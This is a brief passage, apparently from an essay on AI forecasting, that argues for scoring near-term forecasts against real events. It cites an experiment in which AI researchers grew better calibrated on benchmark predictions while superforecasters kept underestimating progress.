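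Scoring the near-term forecasts would help most, because it compares the models with events instead of with one another. But forecasters don't always learn from their scores. In an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, AI researchers' forecasts of benchmark results were better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.
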